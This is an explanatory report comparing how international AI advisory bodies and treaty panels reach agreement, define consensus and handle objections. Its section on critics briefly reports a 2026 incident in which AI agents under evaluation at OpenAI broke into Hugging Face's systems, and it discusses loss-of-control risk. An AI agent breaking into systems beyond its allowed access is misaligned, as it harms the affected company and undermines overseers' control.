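# Decision rules for international advisory bodies on frontier AI: consensus, objections and the rejection of advice

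## What an advisory body decides, and the terms used

An international advisory body on frontier AI is a group of people from several countries who study the most capable AI systems and report their conclusions to a *recipient* with the power to act on them. The recipient may be a governing board, an official or an assembly of states, and is free to disagree. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for instance, has 40 experts, and its main recipients are the UN's member states. A *decision rule* sets how much agreement a draft needs from members to become advice, and how the body deals with members who disagree.

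*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates advisory work from regulation. It describes a Commission on Frontier AI that would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks, while a different organisation would set standards and possibly monitor compliance. US and EU law make the same distinction. Under the US *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a committee's function is "advisory only", and the official or agency concerned decides the matter. A European Commission decision on one of its scientific advisory groups limits the group to an advisory role and does not affect the Commission's right to propose legislation.

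### Why a decision rule matters when nothing is binding

Whether advice needs the support of 21 members out of 40 or all 40 matters even if the recipient may ignore it, because the rule determines, among other things, whether the body gives any advice at all. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) describes the UN's groups of governmental experts, which formally exist to advise the Secretary-General. By established practice, every member must agree to any substantive recommendation. In some cases a single expert's objection prevented agreement on a substantive report, so the Secretary-General had no recommendations to accept or reject.

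The rule also affects how strong the wording is. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the UN Panel, told reporters in July 2026 that its first report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". According to the United Nations transcript, she explained that forty scientists who must agree build toward the centre, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. A secretariat note on consensus from UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's trade law commission, records a complaint about the same effect, that it produces the "lowest common denominator". How far the need for agreement softened the Panel's report is unknown, because there is no version written under a two-thirds rule to compare it with.

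The decision rule seems to affect the political consequences of ignoring advice, though it has no effect on the legal ones. According to a UN legal opinion that UNCITRAL reproduces, a decision has the same legal value whether it is adopted by consensus or by vote. But Ebo and Prizeman, who both work in the UN's disarmament office, observe that negotiators are less likely to reuse language from a text that passed by vote, or from which a state has distanced itself. They add that the conferences reviewing the nuclear non-proliferation treaty may adopt decisions by a two-thirds vote but have never done so, because most states thought such an outcome would be weak.

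This testimony comes from practitioners and concerns governments bargaining over weapons, so it may apply only partly to scientists writing about AI. Still, a government could plausibly set advice aside more easily if 14 of the 40 advisers opposed it, because the government could quote them. When a reporter asked what the Panel would do if governments and companies did not listen, Ressa's answer, given in a personal capacity, was to take the facts to citizens. That works only if citizens can see what the advisers agreed on and how firmly they agreed.

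### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

Someone first has to adopt the body's rules. The members then adopt advice under those rules, and the recipient accepts the advice, rejects it or does nothing. Different people may make each decision, and a majority that suits one decision may not suit another.

The UN General Assembly resolution that created the Panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it 40 members with three-year terms and requires an annual report, but has no rule for how the members agree on a text. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United Kingdom's representative urged them to "agree between themselves" on how to write reports and manage differences of opinion, and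 to publish the procedure. The European Commission's group has less freedom, because the department it advises proposes its rules and must agree to them before the group adopts them.

The recipient of advice may vote on it formally or make no formal decision at all. The Panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties, but the United Nations states in its FAQ that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. A government that dislikes the report therefore cannot vote to reject it and can only disregard it.

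In some bodies, the recipients decide whether to accept the advice as part of adopting it. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for them to justify rejecting the whole summary later. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) credit line-by-line approval with winning the support of 195 governments, but say it also slows the work and leads to political negotiation over scientific summaries.

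These three decisions do not include the votes by which states set up a body. The Assembly adopted the Panel's founding resolution without a vote and appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Neither result is evidence of how far the members agree about AI.

### Consensus, unanimity and objections

*Full consensus* means that no member formally objects. It does not require every member to vote yes. The Panel's founding resolution is an example, since nobody called for a vote on it. On the same day, the United States called for a vote on another text and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

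A *formal objection* is a member's declared opposition that, under the rule, prevents consensus or counts against it. In UN practice, a request for a vote has the same effect. In February 2026 the United States did both, registering a "strong objection" to the Panel and asking for a recorded vote on the appointments. Criticism alone is not a formal objection. At UNCITRAL's 1987 session, for example, the French delegation set out the shortcomings it saw in a draft convention and asked for its full statement to go into the report, but did not oppose the consensus to send the draft on.

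The French statement was a *dissent note*, meaning a footnote, minority report or statement that records disagreement without stopping adoption. A more recent example came in July 2025, when the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs of a UN working group's final report on digital security. The group had a mandate to act by consensus, and the US dissociation did not break that consensus.

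*Unanimity* is stricter and means that every member votes in favour. Suppose that 31 members of a 40-member panel speak for a draft, five abstain and four say nothing. The panel has full consensus because nobody objected, but it does not have unanimity because nine members did not say yes. UN lawyers would count the four silent members as part of the consensus, since they hold that delegations that do not expressly stand aside "must be deemed to have participated in it".

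A vote can also be unanimous without consensus. In 2018 a UN conference on small arms adopted its final document by 98 votes to none, with no abstentions. Ebo and Prizeman call the vote unanimous but say the document did not pass by consensus in the strictest sense, because two states had objected to paragraphs on ammunition and forced separate votes on them. Usage also varies. UNCITRAL's note applies "unanimity" to any vote without a no, even if some members abstain, so a drafter who writes "unanimous" should say how abstentions count.

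*Near-consensus* is agreement that stands despite objections, up to a small number or share that the rule sets in advance. The negotiations on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, show why the limit must be set beforehand. In March 2013 three states (Iran, North Korea and Syria) objected to the final text, and delegations argued over whether overwhelming support could still count as consensus. The conference president ruled that it could not. Supporters took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. If the rules had allowed three objections, the conference itself would have adopted the text. The phrase "broad consensus", which the UN Panel applies to its own report, doesn't specify how many objections are allowed.

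### Terms that depend on counting

The numerical examples below illustrate the remaining terms with a hypothetical panel of 40 members that advises a board of 15 directors. Every member and director votes.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | A required share of votes above one half | Two thirds of 40 members: 27 votes adopt a text |
| Blocking minority | The smallest number of members who can stop a decision under a given rule | Under that two-thirds rule, 14 members |
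| Silence procedure | A text passes if no one objects before a deadline | The chair circulates a draft on Monday, nobody objects by noon on Friday, and the draft is final |
| Concurrent majority | Separate majorities in each of several interest groups | 12 of 20 scientists, 9 of 10 government members and 4 of 10 company members vote yes; the text fails for want of a majority among the companies, although 25 of 40 support it |
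| Rejection threshold | The share of the recipient's votes needed to set advice aside | At 60%, nine of the 15 directors must vote to reject |
| Reverse consensus | Advice takes effect unless every member of the recipient body agrees to reject it | Fourteen directors vote to reject, one does not, and the board has adopted the advice |

*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the University of Oxford, proposed a supermajority rule for an AI panel. An expert committee would have drafted the annual report, and a separate advisory council would have approved it, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not.

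The size of a blocking minority depends on whether the required fraction is of all members or only of those present and voting. Suppose ten of the 40 members abstain. If the rule requires two thirds of all members, a text still needs 27 votes, so four opponents among the remaining 30 can block it. If the rule requires two thirds of those present and voting, which excludes abstainers under the General Assembly's rules, the text needs only 20 votes, and blocking it takes 11 opponents.

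A rejection threshold applies the same arithmetic to the recipient. If nine of 15 directors must vote to reject advice, any seven can block the rejection. The board of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, must meet a threshold of this kind to reject certain advice from governments. Reverse consensus sets the threshold at 100%, so one director can block the rejection.

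### Who the members are and what they are agreeing on

Two bodies with the same decision rule can get quite different results, depending largely on whom their members speak for. Members of the UN Panel serve as experts in a personal capacity, while members of other bodies represent a state, a company or a civil-society organisation. An expert who objects to a sentence is usually making a claim about evidence, and colleagues can reply with better evidence or a narrower sentence. A delegate may be objecting on instructions, in which case evidence will not help much and somebody has to offer a concession or persuade the delegate's superiors. Giving each member a veto may therefore lead an expert panel to drop a few strong sentences, but prevent a body of delegates from agreeing on any text at all. Ebo and Prizeman add that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus, which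 makes opposition look more isolated than it is.

Delegates of states have protections that experts lack. Any state that is a full member of a UN subsidiary organ can insist on a vote. By UN custom, reports of representative organs and of governmental experts also include dissents, generally in the dissenter's own words. UNCITRAL's note bases the right to a vote on the UN Charter, and the custom on the sovereign equality of states. Neither basis covers a scientist serving in a personal capacity. Such a scientist has a right to dissent in print only if the panel's own rules grant it.

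A member appointed as an expert may still answer to a government. Ebo and Prizeman report that the groups of governmental experts increasingly work as negotiations between states. Ukraine abstained on the appointment of the UN Panel and expressed serious reservations about Russia's nominee, citing close links with Russian institutions.

The other difference is the subject of the agreement. A scientific finding is a claim about how things are, for example that a certain safeguard fails under a certain attack, while a policy recommendation is a proposal for what the recipient should do about it. Scientists who cannot agree on a finding can still publish something accurate, such as a range of estimates or a statement that the evidence points both ways. A similar statement is less useful when the question is whether to halt a training run, because the recipient needs a yes or a no, or at least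 a short list of options. A vote of 27 to 13 is an ordinary way to choose between policies, but on a question of fact it mostly shows how uncertain the matter is.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN Panel with Ressa, defended its refusal to make recommendations. He told reporters that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing and that mixing them distorts the truth, citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as one example. Velasco and colleagues likewise argue that keeping assessment separate from regulation protects credibility. Their model is the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which has evaluated the science since 1955 and left safety standards to others. They acknowledge a drawback, that the committee relies on other bodies to act on its findings. A reporter at the Panel's briefing raised the same concern, arguing that decades of describing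 the science of climate change had not worked. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue exists to take up policy.

Findings and recommendations can be hard to separate in practice. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) was written under a mandate to avoid prescribing policy, but it states that using AI's opportunities safely "requires dedicated investments and policies to incentivize equitable access". This is worded as a finding, though much of its content is a recommendation. A body that applies different rules to findings and recommendations therefore needs someone to decide how to classify a disputed sentence.

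Three AI bodies have served as advisers. The UN Panel is a standing body of experts. The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI was a temporary, policy-oriented group that sat from 2023 to 2024 and proposed creating a scientific panel. An international Expert Advisory Panel oversaw work on the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government commissioned and Bengio chaired.

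## How the existing AI advisory bodies reach their conclusions

Four advisory bodies have described in writing how they decide on a final text: the two UN bodies, the group behind the International AI Safety Report, and the scientific panel that advises the European Commission on enforcing the EU's AI Act. Only the EU panel appears to have a published voting rule.

| Body | Who settles the text | Agreement needed or stated | What the recipient can do |
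|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | 39 members | "Majority consensus", undefined | Follow the recommendations or ignore them |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 members | "Broad consensus", undefined | Hear the report and discuss it |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writers | None needed from the state-nominated panel | Use the report or ignore it |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 experts | Majority vote or silence procedure | Decide whether to act on an alert |

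### The High-level Advisory Body's "majority consensus"

The UN Secretary-General selected 38 members of the High-level Advisory Body on AI from governments, companies, civil society and universities, and added a member secretary. Its terms of reference, printed in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), provide for two co-chairs, working groups, and an executive committee that includes every stakeholder group, but they contain no rule for adopting a report.

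According to a note at the front of the report, the text represents "a majority consensus". A majority and a consensus are different standards. A majority of 39 is 20, so a text could have a majority even if 19 people objected, but it would not have a consensus. The note does not include a count of supporters and objectors, or indicate whether anyone took one.

The report says that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", and that members affirm a "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings and recommendations. ("Unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".) A member therefore accepts the report's general direction but may reject any particular sentence. Members' agreement does not commit their employers, which mattered because the body included executives from Google and Microsoft.

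This leaves room for a lot of disagreement. Suppose that six members opposed each of the report's seven recommendations, with as little overlap between the groups as possible. Every recommendation would then have the support of 33 of the 39 members, or 85%, yet every member would have opposed at least one. Nothing suggests that the members split this way, but the note is compatible with it.

The missing count matters most for the proposal to create a new international AI agency. The terms of reference invited the Body to recommend an agency's functions, form and timetable. The members did not recommend creating one for the time being, and listed developments that might change their minds, such as the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems. A government that favours an agency cannot tell from the words "majority consensus" whether three or eighteen members shared its view.

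### The UN Panel's "broad consensus"

The UN Panel's July 2026 report has a nearly identical note. According to the note, the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", no member has to endorse every point, and the agreement is again "broad, but not unilateral". The main changes are that "broad" replaces "majority" and that the note no longer mentions recommendations, since the Panel makes none. "Broad" is the vaguer word, because it could describe agreement among 25 of 40 members or among 39, whereas "majority" at least implies more than half.

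According to the note, the Panel had full discretion over the report's content, its members do not speak for any government or employer, and the report does not represent the views of the UN.

Maria Ressa described a stricter standard when she presented the report. According to the UN's automatic transcript, she called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and said that everything in it had "cleared that bar". Taken literally, this means every member accepts every finding, whereas the printed note allows any member to disagree with any finding. Ressa was talking to reporters, not drafting a rule, so the note is probably the better guide. But a government that wants to rely on a single finding, such as that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking, needs to know whether every member accepts it.

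Haste may explain some of this. The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their report on 1 July, and Ressa said they wrote it in about a month and a half. That left little time to negotiate rules as well as findings.

### What resolution 79/325 leaves out

The UN General Assembly resolution that founded the Panel sets no voting rule or quorum, does not define consensus and creates no governing board to receive the Panel's work. It requires the members to elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. It also allows them to form working groups and consult outside experts informally. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

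Governments have most of their influence before the Panel starts work and after it reports. The Assembly appoints the members and may decide whether the Panel's terms of reference continue during its 82nd session, which opens in 2027. In between, the co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", which the Panel may disregard. The UN secretariat gives the Panel administrative help and any substantive support it requests, but does not direct the scientific work, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*.

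Some earlier drafts gave governments a larger role. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised the first consultations in February, proposed letting the Global Dialogue suggest topics for the Panel to assess. A first full draft followed in March. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, it would have had the Secretary-General appoint an expert committee of 20 to oversee all the Panel's output, and the General Assembly elect an advisory committee of 40 to contribute to that output. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* proposed its two-thirds vote for a two-part structure like this one.

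In May the diplomats leading the talks, from Costa Rica and Spain, instead proposed a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the General Assembly. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* says it would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give the Panel input. The Plenary would also have elected half of the 20-member committee that chose the Panel. It would not have approved reports, but UN member states can insist on a vote in a subsidiary organ to which they belong, so the Plenary would probably have given governments a regular chance to vote on their opinion of the Panel.

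The next UN General Assembly draft, in June, dropped the Plenary, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes. The draft replaced it with a single yearly exchange of views with the Panel, and only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The third revision, later that month, made disclosure compulsory and allowed two exchanges a year. Both changes remained in the final text.

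*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how governments disagreed over their influence on the Panel. Its author, Oweke, now a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted a loose channel through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel that might let governments influence the Panel. Governments widely agreed on protecting the Panel from technology companies, and they also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and money, out of its decisions.

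Oweke writes that governments settled for a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles for running the Panel. Oweke took part on one side of the dispute, but the drafts fit this account. If it is right, the Panel lacks a decision rule at least partly because of the argument over governments' role, and the omission should not be read as a considered judgement that scientists do not need one.

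### Two decisions in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly agreed on the resolution on 26 August 2025, but it divided over the Panel's membership less than six months later, when the United States forced a vote. The result was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

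The US representative objected to more than the names on the list, opposing the Panel "as currently constituted" and calling both it and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote on such a matter, and Mexico regretted a vote on the list as a whole. Ukraine supported the Panel but could not vote against the Russian nominee alone, because the vote covered all 40 names together.

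The United States could therefore end the consensus, but the appointments still went ahead. If the Assembly had needed consensus to appoint the members, the United States alone could have kept the Panel from starting work. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel despite their government's vote against the appointments. They serve in a personal capacity, so the American objection does not count as theirs.

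### Critics ask for a threshold

The members appear not to have published the operating procedures that the British representative asked for on the day of the vote. It is unclear who is responsible for writing them, because the resolution does not assign the task. Oweke expects the co-chairs and vice-chairs to do it, but the British representative addressed the request to all the members.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, published a week after the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked the Panel to explain how it reaches decisions when members disagree, how it handles minority positions and "what threshold constitutes consensus". They also asked for meeting summaries and records of deliberation. They criticized the Panel for understating scientific disagreement when its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus.

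At the report's launch, Yoshua Bengio said that it stresses how uncertain the future of AI is, and that some researchers think progress has reached a plateau while others expect it to continue. Ressa said that the report identifies labour markets as an area where the science does not support confident conclusions. Readers can therefore learn something about disagreement in the field, but not whether the 40 members were themselves divided over a finding, or how many would have preferred stronger or weaker wording. A threshold would supply that information.

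Dignum had been a member of the High-level Advisory Body, which did not state a threshold for its "majority consensus" either.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), attributes the conclusions to the Panel as a whole. One conclusion is that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably keep AI agents under control. The release adds that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

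The press release quotes two members, Bengio and the software engineering researcher Qinghua Lu, but does not explain how the members agreed on any of this. It has no equivalent of the July note about broad consensus, and that note refers to "the present report", so readers cannot assume it covers the brief. According to Oweke, thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. A rule that covered only annual reports would miss the Panel's quickest publications, which may be the ones governments read during a crisis.

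A dispute over conflicts of interest followed within days. On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed. The headline names funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and says that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This does not show that a donor changed any finding. Tucker and colleagues had made the same distinction in July, when they complained that the Panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, but added that this was "not evidence of capture".

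The resolution requires members to disclose their interests but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It also has no recusal rule to keep members from taking part in decisions on questions in which they have an interest. Tucker and colleagues want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with recusal rules.

Oweke counts four Panel members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. If all four recused themselves from a finding about their industry, a two-thirds rule based on all 40 members would still require 27 votes, while one based on the remaining 36 would require 24. Under full consensus, their recusal would remove four possible vetoes.

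The UN's reported acknowledgement partly answers the critics on conflicts of interest, but neither it nor the September press release, issued ten weeks after the critics asked, addresses whether there is a threshold for agreement among members. The press release repeats the assurances of independence from the UN in the June FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Those assurances would be equally true if 21 members had outvoted 19.

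### The International AI Safety Report: the chair and writers decide

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose second full edition came out in February 2026. It works quite differently, because the experts nominated by governments do not have to agree to the text. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the report, and the independent experts who write it have full discretion over its content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to its Expert Advisory Panel. These members comment on drafts and can argue for changes, but even a majority of them cannot block a sentence.

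Outside reviewers also comment. For the 2026 edition, they included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with research institutes and civil-society groups such as RAND, the Royal Society and the Mozilla Foundation. A company that objects to a finding about its own products has to persuade the writers to change it, much as a government's nominee does.

An arrangement like this can produce clear sentences quickly, because nobody has to trade one passage for another. But the text commits very few people. The report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments that supported it. This is a weaker claim than the UN Panel's "broad consensus" but more precise, because readers know not to infer that a country's nominee agreed with a particular finding.

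The writers deal with disagreement by describing it. For example, they report that expert opinion varies greatly on the chance that people lose control of advanced AI. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others consider them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe. A policymaker can learn the range of opinion from this, but not how many advisory panel members are at each end of it.

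Leaving the text to the chair and writers also makes its content depend heavily on who they are. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the UN Panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of its most prominent members, and asked how the Panel had chosen its topics. That question matters more here because the other experts cannot outvote the chair and writers. Publishing the reviewers' comments and the writers' replies would help answer it without giving anyone a veto.

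### The EU panel: votes and alerts

The EU's scientific panel is closer to an ordinary committee, and can decide by majority vote or by a silence procedure. Commission Implementing Regulation 2025/454 provides for up to 60 independent experts, who advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

If all 60 experts voted, 31 would form a simple majority, so a lone dissenter could not hold up advice. Under a silence procedure, one objection is enough to prevent adoption by silence. The procedure therefore works best for texts that few people are likely to contest, provided that the deadline gives busy experts enough time to read the draft. Silence is also weak evidence of support, because only a few experts may have read the draft carefully.

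The panel's most important power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. Under the AI Act, the panel may send one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and approve the alert by vote, so that one expert cannot issue a warning in the panel's name. The Commission may then investigate, for instance by requesting information from the company or evaluating the model, but it is not required to.

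The UN Panel's September brief is the closest thing the UN has to an alert, but it discussed an incident that had already happened and was addressed to the world at large. A qualified alert names a model and goes to an office with legal powers over the model's developer. The developer therefore has a much stronger reason to ask how many experts supported the warning and whether they followed the procedure.

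### What the Global Dialogue does with advice

The UN Panel does not report to a body with comparable powers. It presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a discussion forum that produces co-chairs' summaries and contributions to other UN processes. The Dialogue neither adopts nor rejects the Panel's report, so there is no rejection threshold to set.

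The Dialogue meets for no more than two days a year, and the FAQ states that it is not a regulatory or enforcement body. A government could attend and ignore every finding without anyone recording it. Ressa's statement to reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva" therefore overstates what the Dialogue can do.

The nearest thing to a decision, due in 2027, will be a set of "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". A UN General Assembly resolution instructs the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to consult governments and agree on these understandings. The results will feed into that year's review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The resolution does not define a common understanding or explain how governments are to agree on one.

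The third revision of the UN General Assembly's draft called for a resolution on AI governance, which the Assembly could have put to a vote. The fourth revision replaced this with formal negotiations on a declaration that companies and other interested parties could endorse. The final text calls only for consultations. Without a voting procedure, a few determined governments can probably keep a point out of the common understandings, and the United States has already objected to the Dialogue itself.

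The Panel's findings have no guaranteed place in these consultations. The resolution requires the co-chairs to take account of the summaries of previous Dialogues and of contributions from other stakeholders, but does not mention the Panel's report. A finding will therefore be considered only if the co-chairs put it in a summary or someone raises it in the talks. Otherwise it will be left out, without any government having to vote against it or give a reason.

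## Adopting the decision rule, and what applies until it is adopted

A new body cannot vote on its rules until it knows how many votes are enough to adopt them, and that number is itself one of the rules. Either the founders supply an initial decision rule or the members have to find one that nobody disputes. The founders of the UN's AI Panel did not supply one, because resolution 79/325 does not specify how the Panel's members decide.

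### Four ways to start

The founders can write the decision rule into the founding text. They then choose it before anyone knows who will lose under it, and the members do not have to argue about it at their first meeting. But this makes the founding negotiation harder, and founders who have never seen the body at work may choose a poor rule.

A founding text can instead let the members adopt their own rules by simple majority, as the EU's scientific panel does. On a panel of 40, any 21 members could adopt the rules, so a small group could not prevent the panel from starting. But those 21 could write rules to suit themselves and then require full consensus for any amendment. A single member could then block any change to a rule that 19 had opposed.

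If the members adopt the rules by consensus, nobody can complain later that a hostile majority imposed them. But requiring consensus also lets any member block the body from starting, and a member who wants it to do very little loses nothing by withholding agreement.

The last possibility is to borrow a parent body's rules until the members adopt their own. The UN Environment Programme's *Background document on institutional arrangements of existing science-policy interfaces* (2023) gives two examples. The expert panels that advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, follow the Protocol's rules for committees and working groups unless their terms of reference or a later decision provide otherwise. The IPCC uses the World Meteorological Organization's financial regulations for anything its own financial procedures don't cover. Both fallbacks were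 put in writing in advance. Without such a clause, the members have to decide to borrow rules, and they may have no agreed way to make that decision.

### The chemicals panel's first session

Governments had this problem with the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution. They set it up in June 2025 to advise policymakers, after failing to agree on its founding document a year earlier. Its members are states, which makes it more like the IPCC than like the UN's AI Panel.

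The founding meeting decided that matters of substance and amendments to the rules need consensus, and that procedural matters go to a vote requiring a two-thirds majority. The other rules remained a draft, with much of the text in square brackets to mark it as disputed. When the first plenary opened in Geneva on 2 February 2026, members still had not agreed on how to elect officers, what a chair may do, or who decides whether a question is procedural.

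The secretariat suggested using the rules of the UN Environment Assembly, the body of states that governs UNEP, until the panel adopted its own. Allan, Gutiérrez and Petersmann (2026), in *ISP-CWP Highlights*, report that members argued about this for nearly three hours. Russia, Saudi Arabia, India, Brazil, Kenya, Iran and others wanted to work from the panel's own draft. Switzerland, the UK, the EU, Colombia, Mexico, Nigeria and others were willing to use the Assembly's rules. China proposed applying the Assembly's rules at this session only, with the three agreed rules prevailing in any conflict. Russia warned that a chair without rules "could become a dictator". Members eventually used only the Assembly's rule on elections, and only to elect the chair, Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile.

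The choice of rules mattered for electing the Bureau, the small group of officers that steers the panel between sessions, though observers wondered why it mattered when there was only one candidate for chair. Each UN region has two seats on the Bureau, and Eastern Europe had four candidates, from Czechia, Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Russia. The plenary could have voted at once under the Assembly's rules. *Summary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution* (Allan, Gutiérrez and Petersmann, 2026) reports that Russia was firmly against a vote that its nominee might lose. On Wednesday members elected officers for the four uncontested regions, again under the borrowed rule, and left the Eastern European seats empty.

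Members also disagreed about other uses of voting. No delegation seems to have asked for a general last-resort vote on matters of substance. Colombia recalled that governments had accepted the three agreed rules as a condition of adopting the founding document, so reopening them would have been costly. The disputes were narrower:

- **Bureau seats.** Some members wanted the plenary to vote when a region nominates more candidates than it has seats. A few found this unacceptable.
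- **The secretariat's location.** Kenya and Switzerland had both offered to host it. One member, with support from others, proposed choosing by majority in a secret ballot. Opponents replied that the location was a matter of substance and needed consensus.
- **The draft voting rules.** Allan and colleagues report that several delegates wanted to delete two of these (38.1 and 38.2), which they thought contradicted the rules already agreed.
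- **The method of voting.** Many delegates preferred secret ballots, but members could not agree to make them the default.

On Thursday Colombia complained that members had agreed on only 12 of the 50 rules, and moved to apply the Assembly's rules for the rest of the session. Colombia wanted a vote if members would not accept this. Allan and colleagues recount that 21 other countries and the EU spoke in support. Saudi Arabia opposed the motion on behalf of the Asia-Pacific region, with backing from Russia, Brazil, Argentina and five others.

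The United States, China, Egypt and Pakistan then asked how members could vote on the motion, since they considered adopting a set of rules a matter of substance that needed consensus. That would have let any one member block the motion, whereas if it was procedural, as Colombia held, two thirds of those voting could carry it, or 85 votes if all 127 members took part. Nobody knows whether Colombia had 85 votes. The members also had no agreed way to classify the motion. When one of them had asked on Tuesday for definitions of "matters of substance" and "matters of procedure", others had objected.

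The chair ruled that the plenary would consider the motion. Russia and Saudi Arabia said he was exceeding his mandate but declined to challenge the ruling formally, and the session broke down as members shouted points of order. It was unclear whether members could raise points of order at all. A day earlier, according to Allan and colleagues, the chair had passed over one from Russia because no agreed rule provided for them. Colombia suspended its motion on Friday, and members never voted on it.

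The panel ended the week without an agenda, a location for its secretariat, a plan of work between sessions, a date for its next meeting or an adopted report. Because the meeting had never formally opened, some delegations asked how they could close it. Members did not negotiate the rules for the panel's scientific committee. Even a one-paragraph decision to create a trust fund failed, because Russia, Saudi Arabia and India would not accept its reliance on the Assembly's rules.

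Missing rules were probably not the only cause. Allan and colleagues mention geopolitics, economic interests and a possible wish to hold back pollution science, and say it was unclear which was to blame. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the first session of the Plenary* (2026) blames a small group of countries that refused progress on anything else until the rules were finished. The EU was arguing against those countries, and its count of the rules provisionally agreed, 21 of 52, is also higher than Colombia's. But a government that wanted delay for any reason could easily get it by saying that the rules came first, without having to argue against a trust fund or a work plan.

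The members still have no rules. The chair convened an informal meeting on the draft in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October 2026, and the United Nations invited each member to nominate up to two experts. Ninety members took part, according to Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting*. The secretariat posted the resulting documents on 11 November and scheduled a briefing for 14 December. The members cannot adopt any rules until the resumed first session, where they will also consider how to set the panel's work programme, according to Geneva Environment Network's *Science for Delivering the Global Framework on Chemicals*.

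### Two negotiations without a settled voting rule

The UN's climate and plastics talks have had the same problem for longer, but they are not advisory. Governments there negotiate commitments that may bind them, so they have more reason to fear a vote than members of an advisory panel do.

The 1992 UN climate convention requires its conference of the parties to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. At the first conference, in Berlin in 1995, governments could not agree on draft rule 42, which covers voting. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed a version that would have allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. The conference has since applied all the draft rules except rule 42. It therefore takes its substantive decisions by consensus, although it has never adopted a rule that requires consensus or defines it. In 2011, Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed adding a voting rule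 to the convention itself, without success.

The plastics talks began in 2022 with draft rules that included a voting rule, reproduced in UNEP's *Draft rules of procedure for the work of the intergovernmental negotiating committee* (2024). Under rule 38, members must make every effort to reach consensus on substantive matters. If they cannot, they may decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Procedural matters need only a simple majority. If members disagree about whether a matter is procedural, that question also requires a two-thirds majority, a provision the chemicals panel lacked.

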